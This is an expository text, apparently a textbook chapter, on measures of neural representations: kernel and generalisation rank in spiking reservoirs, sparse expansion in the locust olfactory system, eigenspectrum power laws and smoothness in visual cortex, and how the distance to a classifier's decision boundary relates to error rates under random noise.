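*Edge of chaos and prediction of computational performance for neural circuit models* (Legenstein and Maass, 2007) proposed two measures for such a test. Both use the rank of a matrix of states, which is the number of linearly independent states in it. States are linearly independent when none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

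The *kernel rank* measures how well a network separates inputs. It is the rank of the matrix M whose columns are the network's states after m clearly different inputs. If the rank is m, the equation wᵀM = yᵀ has a solution w for every list y of m target values, so a linear readout can give these inputs any outputs. If the rank is r < m, the readout can choose only r of the outputs freely.

The three-unit network with two brightness patches shows why nonlinearity matters. The inputs (0.6, 0.5), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) have only two entries each, so their matrix has rank 2. The network maps them to the states (0.6, 0.5, 1.0), (0.5, 0.6, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), whose matrix has rank 3. A linear readout of the states can therefore assign any outputs to the three inputs, which a linear readout of the brightnesses cannot do.

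For the *generalisation rank*, the inputs are many noisy versions of a few originals. A low rank is better here because it means that noise moves the state in few directions. In the toy network, the noisy copies (0.6, 0.5), (0.59, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.51) lead to states that all satisfy h₃ = 10(h₁ − h₂). These states lie in a plane through the origin, and their rank is only 2.

### Why a low rank should help generalisation

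The argument for the second measure uses the *VC dimension* from statistical learning theory. The VC dimension of a set of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label "yes" or "no" in every possible combination. If it is much smaller than the number of training examples, the error on new examples from the same source is unlikely to be much higher than the error on the training examples.

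Legenstein and Maass proved that, for a fixed network with linear readouts and a finite set of inputs, the VC dimension is either r or r + 1, where r is the rank of the states those inputs produce. The readout outputs "yes" if w · h is at least zero and "no" otherwise, and one entry of h is always 1 so that the threshold can vary.

The lower bound follows from the definition of rank. There are r inputs whose states are linearly independent, so for any values we choose for these inputs, some w produces them. If we choose 1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no", we can get all 2^r possible labellings.

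For the upper bound, suppose that readouts could label some r + 2 states in every possible way. These states lie in an r-dimensional space, so by Radon's theorem they can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. A group's convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains it. With four points in a plane, for example, either one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or two line segments that connect pairs of points cross. A readout that answered "yes" for one group and "no" for the other would have to give a point in the overlap a value that is both at least zero and below zero. This is impossible, so the VC dimension is at most r + 1.

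We can tighten this to exactly r, because the boundary w · h = 0 passes through the origin. Any r + 1 states in r dimensions are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero, with at least one positive weight after flipping all the signs if necessary. No readout can output "no" for every state with a positive weight and "yes" for every state with a negative weight. The same weighted sum of the values w · h would then be negative, but it must be zero because the weighted sum of the states is zero.

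The theorem applies to any set of inputs and does not distinguish noise from signal. A network that separates many different inputs also has a high VC dimension. The generalisation rank measures noise only because its inputs are chosen to come from a few originals.

### A test with 540 spiking neurons

Legenstein and Maass tested the measures in simulated circuits of 540 spiking neurons on a three-dimensional grid, with a randomly chosen fifth of the neurons inhibitory. They simulated 20 random circuits for each of 90 combinations of typical connection length (ten values) and connection strength (nine values).

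The inputs came from 80 templates, each consisting of four random 200-millisecond spike trains with an average rate of 20 spikes per second. To create noisy versions, the researchers shifted every spike by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. The state was the vector of the neurons' smoothed spike trains at the end of the input. The researchers trained a linear readout on 2,000 noisy examples to sort the templates into two arbitrary classes of 40, then tested it on 500 more. Even the best circuits performed far from perfectly, which the researchers attribute to the circuits' small size relative to the difficulty of the task.

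The researchers computed the kernel rank from the states for 500 different templates, and the generalisation rank from the states for 125 noisy versions of each of four templates. Circuits with weak, short connections had a low kernel rank, so they separated the templates poorly. Circuits with strong, long connections had a high generalisation rank, and their readouts did much worse on new examples than on the training examples.

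The best circuits lay in between, and the kernel rank minus the generalisation rank predicted their location quite well. Each measure alone could explain only one side of the map of 90 combinations. Legenstein and Maass knew of no theoretical basis for combining the two measures into a single number, but found that the difference worked. They also had no rule for choosing the number of inputs, which limits both ranks.

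The difference between the two ranks is small compared with the ranks themselves. In *Methods for Estimating the Computational Power and Generalization Capability of Neural Microcircuits* (Maass, Legenstein and Bertschinger, 2004), which introduced the measures, both ranks varied from roughly 200 to 450 across the map, but the difference varied only from about 0 to 20. Noisy copies of four templates therefore produced states that spanned nearly as many directions as those produced by 500 unrelated templates. In the later paper, the kernel rank had an average standard deviation of 13 among circuits with the same settings, and the predictions came from averages over 20 circuits.

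Legenstein and Maass found that the two matrices did not reach full rank, even with strong noise inside the circuit. Random deviations are almost never linearly dependent, so they would be expected to produce full rank, but many neurons never fired. In ordered circuits, a typical input activated only about 100 of the 540 neurons, and the entry for a silent neuron stayed at exactly zero unless the noise was strong enough to make it fire. The kernel rank could still reach about 200 because different inputs activated different neurons.

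A simpler measure, based only on which neurons fired at least once, predicted performance almost as well. It is the average number of neurons that fired for only one of two different templates, minus the average number that fired for only one of two noisy copies. Much of the ranks' success may therefore come from changes in which neurons fire.

### One spike shifted by half a millisecond

Legenstein and Maass also used these circuits to test how well the edge of chaos predicts performance. They gave each circuit two ten-second inputs that were identical except that one spike came 0.5 milliseconds later in the second, and they kept the random noise inside the circuit the same in both runs. They estimated a Lyapunov exponent from the distance between the two states 1.5 seconds after the shifted spike. The line on the map where this exponent was zero ran through the region of best performance.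 Its position hardly depended on when they measured the distance. For one series of circuits, the exponent reached zero at a connection length of 1.94 when measured one second after the spike and 1.91 when measured two seconds after.

The shift had to be small because large differences in input leave lasting differences in state for most settings, so they do not show whether a circuit amplifies small differences. Maass and colleagues had earlier used inputs that differed for one second, then measured whether the states were still apart two seconds later. By that test, the circuits that performed best were less ordered than those at the edge of chaos, and they concluded that the edge of chaos was "not a reliable predictor".

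Even with the better measurement, Legenstein and Maass considered the edge of chaos an unsatisfactory predictor. The edge is a line, so it cannot show how far the region of good performance extends on either side. The exponent also doesn't show why a circuit performs badly, whereas the two ranks show whether it separates inputs too weakly or responds too much to noise. And one line cannot identify the best circuits for different tasks if those circuits lie in different regions.

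They demonstrated the last problem in smaller circuits of 135 neurons, which they adjusted in 13 steps between two conditions observed in living brains. Neurons receive little background input in one condition and constant, heavy background input in the other. One task was again to recognise spike patterns despite shifts in timing. In the other task, the readout had to classify pairs of firing rates, so exact spike timing was noise. The best settings differed between the tasks, and the difference in ranks predicted both settings quite well because the researchers computed the generalisation rank from whatever counted as noise in each task.

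The sign of the largest exponent also does not show how many directions are unstable or whether the readout uses them. In the chaotic network that Lajoie and colleagues simulated, few directions were unstable, and a simple readout still worked well.

### What a rank leaves out

The rank counts directions but ignores how far the states extend along them. Legenstein and Maass computed it with MATLAB's standard function, which by default counts almost any direction along which the states extend further than the computer's rounding error. In the toy network, noisy copies have a rank of 2 whether the brightness flickers by 0.01 or by a millionth, although the smaller flicker would rarely affect a choice.

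The generalisation rank can therefore overstate or understate how much noise harms a readout. Suppose two templates lead to states a distance of 1 apart. If noise moves the state by 0.001 along each of 50 directions, the generalisation rank is about 50, but the noise barely affects a readout. If noise moves the state by 1 along the line between the two templates and nowhere else, it adds only 1 to the rank, but the readout makes many mistakes. This second kind of noise is information-limiting, and d-prime would reveal it.

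The measure also depends on exact zeros. In a reservoir of tanh units with independent noise in every unit, hardly any activity is exactly zero, and both ranks would usually reach the maximum that the number of units and inputs allows. Their difference would then be zero however well the reservoir worked.

One remedy is to count only directions whose extent exceeds some larger threshold, but the result then depends on the threshold. Legenstein and Maass tried a related approach, rounding each neuron's activity to one of eleven levels because a biological readout has limited precision. The readouts' performance changed only slightly, with some improvement in very active circuits. The ranks still predicted performance well, although they overestimated the improvement. However, rounding does not reliably stop small differences from affecting the rank. For example, the states (1, 0.5) and (0.5,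 0.25) have a rank of 1, but rounding to one decimal place changes the second to (0.5, 0.3) and raises the rank to 2.

*What Makes a Bacterial Model a Good Reservoir Computer?* (Alonso Bartolomé, Faulon and Hinaut, 2026) applied the measures to simulated microbes. The input was a pair of sugar concentrations, and the state was a growth curve with 200 time points over 20 hours. Growth acts as a nonlinear reservoir partly because the cells use up one sugar before switching to the other.

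A linear readout learned 100 arbitrary classifications of 20 sugar mixtures from noisy samples. It was right about 60% of the time when given only the sugar concentrations, but almost always right when given the growth curves of some species. The rank difference and the accuracy generally rose together as the readout received more of each curve.

The comparison between species was less reliable. Accuracy for *Staphylococcus aureus* rose sharply while its rank difference only went from 12 to 14, and *Bacillus subtilis* needed a larger rank difference than other species to reach the same accuracy. Among 29 mutants of *Escherichia coli*, one lacking the enzyme enolase did worse than others with equal rank differences.

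The rank difference also depended on the choice of samples. Alonso Bartolomé and colleagues computed the generalisation rank from 20 noisy versions of each of five mixtures. In two of these mixtures, the cells happened to switch sugars at nearly the same time. The generalisation rank temporarily rose faster around that time, so the rank difference fell even though accuracy did not. The researchers conclude that the measure has limited practical use, especially when the ranks are low.

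Rosati, Toschi and Duggento (2026), in *Entropy, Inhibition and Memory in Balanced Spiking Reservoirs*, report a "kernel quality" that they credit to Legenstein and Maass. They compute it as a ratio rather than a rank, dividing the average squared distance between states for different input symbols by the average squared distance between states for the same symbol. In their simulations of 5,000 spiking neurons with four symbols, this ratio was between 3.1 and 5.9 and increased with the strength of inhibition.

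Unlike a rank, the ratio accounts for the size of the noise, but it does not show whether a linear readout can produce the outputs a task requires. If four symbols lead to tight clouds at the corners of a square, the ratio is very high, yet no linear readout can answer "yes" for two opposite corners and "no" for the other two. The kernel rank would reveal this, because the four corners have a rank of 3, not 4, when the constant entry is included.

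Rosati and colleagues also removed all connections between neurons in one of their networks. The ratio rose slightly, so the separation had come entirely from the way the input reached different neurons, but the network's memory of the previous symbol disappeared. In the intact networks, stronger inhibition improved both separation and memory, so the two do not always conflict. However, this memory is useful information about past input rather than sensitivity to input noise, and the experiment did not vary the noise in the symbols.

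### Expansion into many rarely active neurons

Fixed random networks can also separate inputs without recurrence, by passing them to a much larger population of neurons that rarely fire. In the locust's smell system, about 800 projection neurons, which respond broadly and noisily to odours, send signals to about 50,000 Kenyon cells, which respond to few odours and do so reliably. Jortner (2013), in *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations*, analysed a simplified version of this circuit.

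In the model, N projection neurons each fire with probability p in a short time window, and each connects to a given Kenyon cell with probability c. The Kenyon cell fires if the number of active neurons connected to it reaches a threshold. This number has a mean of Npc and a variance of Npc(1 − pc). With N = 800, c = ½ and p between 0.125 and 0.2, the mean is 50 to 80 and the standard deviation is about 7 to 8. For about 1% of the cells to fire, the threshold has to be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is roughly 70 to 100 active inputs. The measured threshold is about 100, and real Kenyon cells respond to 1 to 2% of odours.

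Jortner argues that Kenyon cells differ most from one another when the connection probability c is one half, as in the locust. If each of N projection neurons is active with probability p, an average of 2Npc(1 − c) active neurons connect to exactly one of two given cells, and this number is largest at c = ½. For p = 0.2 it is 80, compared with about 4 if each cell had only ten inputs. However, the correlation between the two cells' inputs, c(1 − p)/(1 − pc), is also higher, at 0.44 compared with 0.01 for ten inputs. Connecting half of the neurons therefore maximises the absolute difference between cells, which helps against a fixed amount of noise inside each cell. It does not maximise the difference relative to how much their inputs vary.

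To study noise tolerance, Jortner calculated how the distance between two patterns changes from one population to the next. The distance is the share of neurons that are active in one pattern but not in the other. He found that close patterns become closer and distant patterns more distant, with a sharp boundary that depends on the firing threshold. In the locust, Kenyon cells generalise across patterns that differ by fewer than about 50 to 100 projection neurons and discriminate between patterns that differ by more.

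The calculation has a flaw that affects this conclusion. It assumes that the differences between two patterns all change a cell's input in the same direction, and it counts the cells that an increase would switch on together with those that a decrease would switch off. But some projection neurons stop firing while others start, so their effects partly cancel. For very different patterns, the formula gives distances close to 100%, although the distance cannot exceed 2% if each pattern activates 1% of the Kenyon cells.

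One can redo the calculation without this assumption. Suppose that an odour activates 160 projection neurons and that noise replaces 16 of them with 16 others, so the two patterns share 90% of their active neurons. Across Kenyon cells, the inputs for the two patterns have a correlation of 0.9. About 86% of the active Kenyon cells stay active despite the noise if the threshold lets half of all Kenyon cells fire, but only about 54% do if it lets 1% fire.

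The higher threshold makes the set of active cells less reliable because most of those cells only just reach it. When 1% of cells are active, they exceed the threshold by about two inputs on average, while the noise typically changes a cell's input by almost three. The two patterns still become closer by Jortner's measure, differing in 4% of the projection neurons but 0.9% of the Kenyon cells, mainly because so few Kenyon cells fire.

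The high threshold separates unrelated odours better. Two random patterns of 160 projection neurons share about 20% of their active neurons. With half of the Kenyon cells active, the two odours share about 56% of the active cells, but when the high threshold leaves only 1% active, they share about 3%. The high threshold thus improves discrimination but worsens generalisation, and the best threshold depends on how much noise there is and how similar the odours are.

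Expansion also lets a linear readout learn arbitrary responses to more odours, provided that noise does not change the set of active cells too much. The states of 800 projection neurons have a rank of at most 800, however many odours there are, whereas 50,000 Kenyon cells allow a much higher kernel rank.

Recordings show that Kenyon cells respond very reliably to repeats of the same odour. Either noise in the projection neurons replaces fewer inputs than in the example, or the real circuit differs from the model in ways that protect it from noise. One difference is that a large inhibitory neuron receives signals from the Kenyon cells and suppresses those cells, which adjusts their effective threshold to the total activity. This keeps the number of active cells stable when input strength varies, but it does not stop noise from changing which cells are active.

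In a large random expansion, the overlap between two output patterns depends only on the overlap between the input patterns, the number of active neurons and the threshold. If a noisy copy of an odour and a different odour share equally many active neurons with the original odour, their output patterns will therefore be equally far from the original's. To treat them differently, a circuit has to learn which differences matter. In the locust, the connections from Kenyon cells to some of their target neurons change with the timing of spikes, so this learning could take place in the readout, as in reservoir computing.

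## How many dimensions a smooth representation can use

Unlike the kernel rank, the *eigenspectrum* of a set of states shows how far the states extend along each direction. To compute it, one collects the states for many stimuli, subtracts their average and finds the direction along which they vary most, the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. The eigenspectrum is the list of variances λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, … along these components. It often roughly follows a power law,

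λ_n = c n^(−α),

where c is a constant and α is the *eigenspectrum exponent*. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with a slope of −α.

The exponent α determines how many dimensions the states effectively use. This number is usually measured by the *participation ratio*, the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares. The ratio equals k if the variance is spread equally over k components. With 10,000 components, it is about 4,000 when α is 0.5, 58 when α is 1 and 2.5 when α is 2. A small exponent therefore lets a linear readout use many directions, but it also makes the state more sensitive to small changes in the stimulus.

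### Why slow decay makes the state move fast

Suppose the stimulus is a single angle θ, such as the tilt of a line. In a model used by Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, the units come in pairs, and the n-th pair has the activities

n^(−α/2) cos nθ and n^(−α/2) sin nθ.

As the line turns through a full circle, the first pair goes through one cycle and the hundredth goes through a hundred. The variance of the n-th pair is proportional to n^(−α), so the later components of the eigenspectrum vary most rapidly with the stimulus. Real neurons mix these patterns, but the mixing only rotates the axes of the state space and leaves the eigenspectrum unchanged.

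If θ changes by a small amount δ, the n-th pair moves by about n times its amplitude times δ. The whole state moves by a squared distance of about S δ², where

S = 1^(2−α) + 2^(2−α) + 3^(2−α) + …

When α is 4, this sum is 1.64 even for infinitely many pairs, so the state moves 1.28 times as far as the stimulus. When α is 2, every pair contributes 1, so S equals the number of pairs and grows without limit as the population grows. The sum stays finite only if α is above 3.

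For α = 2 and infinitely many pairs, the exact squared distance is πδ − δ²/2. A turn of 0.01 radians moves the state by 0.177, and a turn of 0.0001 radians moves it by 0.0177. Shrinking the turn by a factor of a hundred shrinks the state change only by a factor of ten, so the map has no finite Lipschitz constant. The states form a fractal curve. *The fractal brain* (Grosu, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) defines fractals as having fine structure at arbitrarily small scales.

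The distance still goes to zero as the input change does. This stops being true if α is 1 or less and the total variance stays fixed as the population grows. The finest components then account for nearly all of the variance, and two stimuli that differ by a tiny amount lead to uncorrelated states.

### The bound for stimuli with more dimensions

A stimulus that can vary in d independent ways allows many more patterns. The number of wave patterns with up to k cycles grows as k^d, so the n-th component has roughly n^(1/d) cycles. It contributes about n^(2/d) × n^(−α) to the squared distance, and the sum of these contributions is finite only if

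α > 1 + 2/d.

The bound is 3 for a single angle, 1.5 for d = 4 and 1.02 for d = 100. For natural images, which vary in very many ways, it is practically 1.

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, proved that a population code cannot be smooth if its eigenspectrum decays more slowly than this. Smooth here means differentiable, so a Jacobian exists at every stimulus. The wave patterns make the reason easy to see, but the proof does not depend on them.

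The bound is necessary for smoothness but not sufficient. For example, a single unit that is on for half of all angles and off for the rest has only one principal component, so its spectrum falls as fast as possible, but its activity jumps at two angles. The bound also applies only in the limit of an infinite population, because a finite number of smooth units always gives a smooth map. If the exponent in a recording is too low, the stretch would keep growing as more neurons were added, provided they continued the same pattern.

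### Ten thousand neurons in mouse visual cortex

Stringer and colleagues tested the prediction on recordings of ten thousand neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice, made while the mice viewed each natural image twice. Ordinary principal component analysis would include trial-to-trial noise as part of the response, so they used *cross-validated principal component analysis* (cvPCA). They found the components from one set of presentations, then computed the covariance between the first and second responses along each component. The noise in the two presentations is independent, so it averages out, as it does in cross-validated distances.

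The variance of the n-th component fell approximately as 1/n. Stringer and colleagues found the same scaling after whitening the images, which removes the power-law spectrum that natural images have. The image spectrum alone therefore does not explain the scaling in the neural responses.

The theory also predicts steeper spectra for stimuli that vary in fewer ways, and Stringer and colleagues confirmed this. Tatsukawa and Teramae report that the measured exponents agreed well with 1 + 2/d. In monkeys, *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* likewise reports that the dimension of the population response changes systematically with the complexity of the stimulus.

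The exponent was just at the bound, which suggested that the visual cortex uses as many dimensions as it can while keeping its representation smooth. This interpretation depends on measuring the exponent very accurately, since an exponent of 0.9 would be below the bound and one of 1.2 would leave dimensions unused.

### A bias in the estimated exponent

Noise does not add to the variances that cvPCA reports, but it can change the directions along which cvPCA measures them. Suppose two neurons have signal variances of 4 and 1, and strong noise makes them rise and fall together. The first component will then lie close to the diagonal along which the noise pushes both neurons, and the second will be perpendicular to it. The signal variance is 2.5 along both diagonals, so cvPCA reports a flat spectrum of 2.5 and 2.5 instead of 4 and 1.

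In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) simulated responses that matched the signal and noise in the original seven mouse recordings but had a known power law. cvPCA underestimated the exponent both when signal and noise varied along the same directions and when their directions were independent, although the bias was smaller in the first case. Signal and noise tend to share directions in the brain, so the bias in real data may be smaller than in the simulations with independent directions.

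Their alternative method makes estimates, unbiased by noise, of the averages of the variances, their squares, their cubes and so on, without estimating individual components. It then looks for a spectrum that reproduces these averages. A *broken power law* fitted the mouse data, though no single power law did. Its exponent was about 0.5 for the first ten components and averaged 1.20 across recordings for the rest, compared with 1.01 from cvPCA.

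Whether this makes the representation lower-dimensional depends on the measure. The broken power law needs 357 components to reach 75% of the variance, while a 1/n law needs 902, but the broken law's participation ratio is 1.68 times as high. This ratio is very sensitive to the largest components, and the broken law spreads variance more evenly among them. With the rounded exponents and 10,000 components, the first ten components hold about 30% of the variance under either law, but the first component holds about 6% under the broken law instead of 10%. The peer-reviewed version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), retains the broken power law and calls the representation substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work had suggested.

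The smoothness bound applies to the tail, and a tail exponent of 1.2 satisfies it for any stimulus with more than ten dimensions. The reanalysis therefore supports the idea that the code is smooth but undermines the claim that it is as high-dimensional as smoothness allows.

However, the new method is less informative about the far tail than about the first few hundred components. With the rounded exponents, the components after the 500th together contribute less than 0.1% of the sum of squared variances, and even less to the sums of higher powers. The estimated exponent in the far tail depends mainly on the total variance and on the assumption that the tail follows a power law.

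### Spectra in monkeys and humans

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, applied cvPCA to recordings from macaque primary visual cortex and again found an exponent close to 1 for natural images. They had data from only 166 neurons and caution that the exponent may not have converged. Because they used the same estimator as the mouse study, their result may have the same bias.

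In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) analysed functional magnetic resonance imaging data from people who had each viewed about 10,000 natural scenes several times. This imaging measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. They found components with one set of images and measured their covariance across repeated presentations of other images. They also averaged neighbouring components to detect signals too weak to measure individually.

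The variance followed a power law over almost four orders of magnitude in the number of components. The exponent was about 1.6 and very similar across participants. When the researchers shuffled the image labels, the measured covariance fell to zero on average, so the long tail reflects responses to the images. Many components were also shared between people, once the researchers rotated one person's state space to match another's.

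Gauthaman and colleagues warn against comparing this exponent directly with the one from mice, because its value depends on the statistical estimator. The measurements also differ, because each voxel in the human data averages over a great many neurons, which blurs fine patterns. Later components in these data varied over smaller distances across the cortex, so the blurring could make the spectrum steeper than that of the neurons themselves.

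Gauthaman and colleagues conclude that the representation has no fixed dimension and extends over every direction the data can resolve. Its participation ratio can still be very low. A power law with an exponent of 1.6 has a participation ratio of about 4.5, even with infinitely many components. The later components carry reliable information about the images but only a small part of the variance.

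### Steeper spectra in robust artificial networks

Kong and colleagues also compared ordinary versions of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, with versions trained to resist adversarial perturbations. The exponent was higher in the robust versions in every layer they examined. But it was still much less than 1, even though the robust versions handled small image changes better than the ordinary ones.

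The low exponents suggested that much of the networks' activity encodes fine detail. To check this, Kong and colleagues presented patches with stripes of varying width and recorded which width each unit responded to most. Many units responded most to the finest stripes, but few cells in the macaque's visual cortex do. Robust training raised a score of similarity to the macaque from 0.763 to 0.817 for ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 for ResNet-18. The improvement for ResNet-18 is smaller than the standard deviation of either score, about 0.04.

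Robust training changes a network in many ways, so the comparison does not show that a steeper spectrum causes robustness. Kong and colleagues suggest penalising slow spectral decay during training. Nassar, Sokól and colleagues had already tried a version of this in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020), imposing a 1/n spectrum on artificial networks. They reported that this made the networks more robust to adversarial perturbations. This is better evidence of a causal link, although the smoothness theorem does not guarantee one, because a map can have a steep spectrum without being smooth.

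Lowering the dimension may also have a disadvantage. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) compared 568 layers from networks trained on different tasks and data. Layers with a higher effective dimension tended to be better at predicting responses in the visual cortex of monkeys and humans, and at learning new categories of images. The result on new categories fits the theory of few-shot learning, in which more dimensions help if the radius of each category stays the same.

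Kong and colleagues, by contrast, found that the robust networks, which had a slightly lower dimension, better predicted responses in the macaque's primary visual cortex. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Elmoznino and Bonner mostly studied later visual areas and averaged each feature over the whole image before computing the dimension. This averaging removes much of the fine spatial detail that Kong and colleagues measured. Elmoznino and Bonner also note that the effective dimension depends on a network's architecture and that rescaling the network's units can change it.

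### Can a very sensitive code still be accurate?

Researchers had widely assumed that a population must stay out of the fractal regime because small disturbances would make its code unreliable there. Tatsukawa and Teramae tested this assumption by calculating the Fisher information, which limits how precisely any unbiased readout can estimate the stimulus.

Their model contains two kinds of noise. The angle θ receives random input noise with a standard deviation of σ₁ before it reaches the neurons. Each neuron then adds its own independent noise with a standard deviation of σ₀, the same for all neurons. Both kinds follow a normal distribution and are assumed to be small. The input noise produces information-limiting correlations, so the saturation formula for noisy clouds applies. With I₀ = S/σ₀² and ε = σ₁², it gives

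I = S / (σ₀² + σ₁² S),

where S is the same sum that determines how fast the state moves.

Tatsukawa and Teramae set both σ₀ and σ₁ to 0.01 in their main example. When the exponent α is 4, S is 1.64 and the information is about 6,200. As α falls to 3, S grows to infinity and the information rises to its maximum of 1/σ₁², or 10,000. Below 3 the code is fractal, but the information stays at 10,000. In d dimensions the same change happens at 1 + 2/d. The critical exponent is a real transition point in this calculation, but coding gets worse only when α rises above it, where the code is smooth.

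A sensitive code has this advantage because it makes differences between stimuli larger relative to the neurons' own noise. With α = 2, two angles 0.0001 radians apart lead to states 0.0177 apart, almost twice the standard deviation of the neural noise along the line between those states. With α = 4, the states are only 0.00013 apart, about a hundredth of that standard deviation. The sensitive code also amplifies input noise, but by the same factor as real changes in the angle, so the ratio between the two does not get worse.

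Tatsukawa and Teramae also point out that a slower decay adds activity in the fine components without disturbing the coarse ones. They simulated a readout with access to only some of the neurons. When they removed the neurons with the finest patterns first, its accuracy barely changed until few neurons were left. Accuracy fell much earlier when they removed those with the coarsest patterns first.

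The derivation seems to have a gap because it approximates each neuron's response by a straight line over the range of the input noise, and a fractal map has no such approximation. Neurons beyond the 628th pair go through a whole cycle within 0.01 radians. Tatsukawa and Teramae therefore also simulated a readout that used the full probability distribution instead of the straight-line approximation. As they added neurons, the inverse of the readout's error variance approached the formula's value. The agreement worsened only when the neural noise was very strong. The result is well supported within the model, but real neurons fire discrete spikes, and their noise is neither equal nor independent across neurons.

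### Smoothness or energy

If every exponent below the critical value gives the same accuracy, accuracy alone cannot explain why the cortex would sit at that value. Tatsukawa and Teramae propose that the reason is energy. They measure the cost of a code by the summed squares of all responses, which in the model is

1 + 2^(−α) + 3^(−α) + …

Energy use always falls as α rises. Below the critical exponent, a steeper spectrum saves energy without losing information, but above it, further savings reduce accuracy. If energy has a small weight compared with information, the best exponent is exactly 1 + 2/d, the value that Stringer and colleagues derived from smoothness.

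For natural images, however, the critical exponent is close to 1, where an infinite population would also need infinite energy. With very many stimulus dimensions, the best exponent must therefore be somewhat above 1, by an amount that depends on the weight given to energy. The theory could match the tail exponent of 1.2 that Pospisil and Pillow estimated, but only if the weight were chosen to fit the data. When Tatsukawa and Teramae repeated their calculation with a broken power law, the information still increased as the exponents fell. This result does not undermine their argument about accuracy, but a tail exponent of 1.2 is not the critical value that both theories were meant to explain.

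The two accounts agree about when a response is smooth but define robustness differently. Stringer and colleagues ask whether a small change in the input moves the state only a little, which is a property of the map f. Tatsukawa and Teramae ask how accurately the best possible readout can recover the input, which depends on both f and g. In the model with a single angle, a code with α = 2 is robust by the second definition but not by the first.

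Which of these matters for behaviour depends on the brain's actual readout. The best possible readout is built with full knowledge of how every neuron responds to every stimulus. A readout that has to learn from examples may do much worse. Suppose a linear readout learns to output 1 for one angle, using the smallest weights that can do so. With 10,000 pairs of neurons and α = 4, its output is still 0.9999 after the line turns by 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. With α = 1, the output drops to about 0.47. This drop is harmful if the turn is noise, but useful if the task requires telling the two angles apart. Tatsukawa and Teramae cite work by Bordelon and Pehlevan which found that a readout can learn better from an unsmooth code than from a smooth one when examples are few and the code suits the task.

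There is also a factual disagreement about why the cortex has its spectrum. Measuring the exponent more precisely will not settle it as long as both theories predict nearly the same value. Pospisil and Pillow suggest another possible explanation, based on Atick and Redlich's work on efficient coding. The most efficient linear code has a flat spectrum when the input contains little noise. When the input is noisy, the code should average over inputs, which makes the spectrum fall steeply. A broken power law might therefore result from noise in the input and in the neurons, without a separate requirement for smoothness.

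## Worst-case input changes and inputs the network cannot tell apart

A small input change can still produce a large output change in a smooth map, because smoothness keeps the ratio between them finite but not necessarily small. Even a linear readout, whose Jacobian is the same everywhere, can respond a hundred times more to one input change than to another of the same length.

Suppose a readout has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and every input changes by 0.01. If the signs of the changes are random, the output change is a sum of 10,000 terms of ±0.0001, which typically has a size of √10,000 × 0.0001, or 0.01. If each change has the same sign as its weight, all the terms add up and the output changes by 1, a hundred times as much. Both input changes have length 1, no single weight is large, and the readout's Lipschitz constant is only 1.

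If the network's choice switches once the output has moved by 0.5, half of the worst-case change is enough to switch it, but a random change would have to be 50 standard deviations from the average.

### How far away the boundary is

The same factor appears in how far an input must move before its class changes. Suppose the nearest point of a flat boundary is a distance r away. In a direction at an angle θ to the shortest route, the boundary is r/cos θ away. In n dimensions, the cosine for a random direction is typically about 1/√n, so the distance is about √n r, or 100r for an input with 10,000 dimensions.

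Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, also studied a case between random and chosen noise. They picked m random directions in the n-dimensional input space and looked for the smallest harmful change that combined only those. On average, m random directions capture a fraction m/n of the squared length of any fixed vector, so the size of this change is about √(n/m) r, where r is the size of the smallest harmful change in any direction. With 100 random directions in 10,000 dimensions, it is only 10r, so noise can be harmful even when the choice is limited to a hundredth of the dimensions.

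Fawzi and colleagues proved that nearly the same result holds for boundaries that curve gently enough. When m is a hundredth of n, the boundary's radius of curvature has to be at least several hundred times r. They then measured four image classifiers, with m ranging from n down to n/100. The average distance in the random subspaces was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted value, which suggests that the boundaries are quite flat near real images. The boundaries also looked flat in two-dimensional slices through image space, except where several classes met, but they did not measure the curvature in all dimensions.

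*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same √n scaling for uniformly or normally distributed noise when the classifier is linear and its weights are chosen at random.

### What errors in random noise reveal

Random noise is a more useful test when it is strong enough to cause some errors. If every input receives independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ, the noise along the shortest route to a flat boundary also has a standard deviation of σ. The share of noisy copies that cross the boundary is μ = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is below t. Solving for the distance gives

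r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example for small colour photographs with 3,072 values. If σ is 0.1 and 1% of the noisy copies cause errors, the nearest error is only 0.23 from the original photograph, although the noise has a typical length of 5.54.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks. For each test image, they estimated the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. Adversarial perturbations are thus about as small as we would expect from the error rate in noise.

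The prediction can fail for individual images. A network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph (σ = 0.08) as a miniature poodle. From this rate, the formula predicts that the nearest input classified as a poodle is at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong class found an input classified as an indri, a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, the network would classify 38% of the noisy copies as indris, so the boundary is probably curved.

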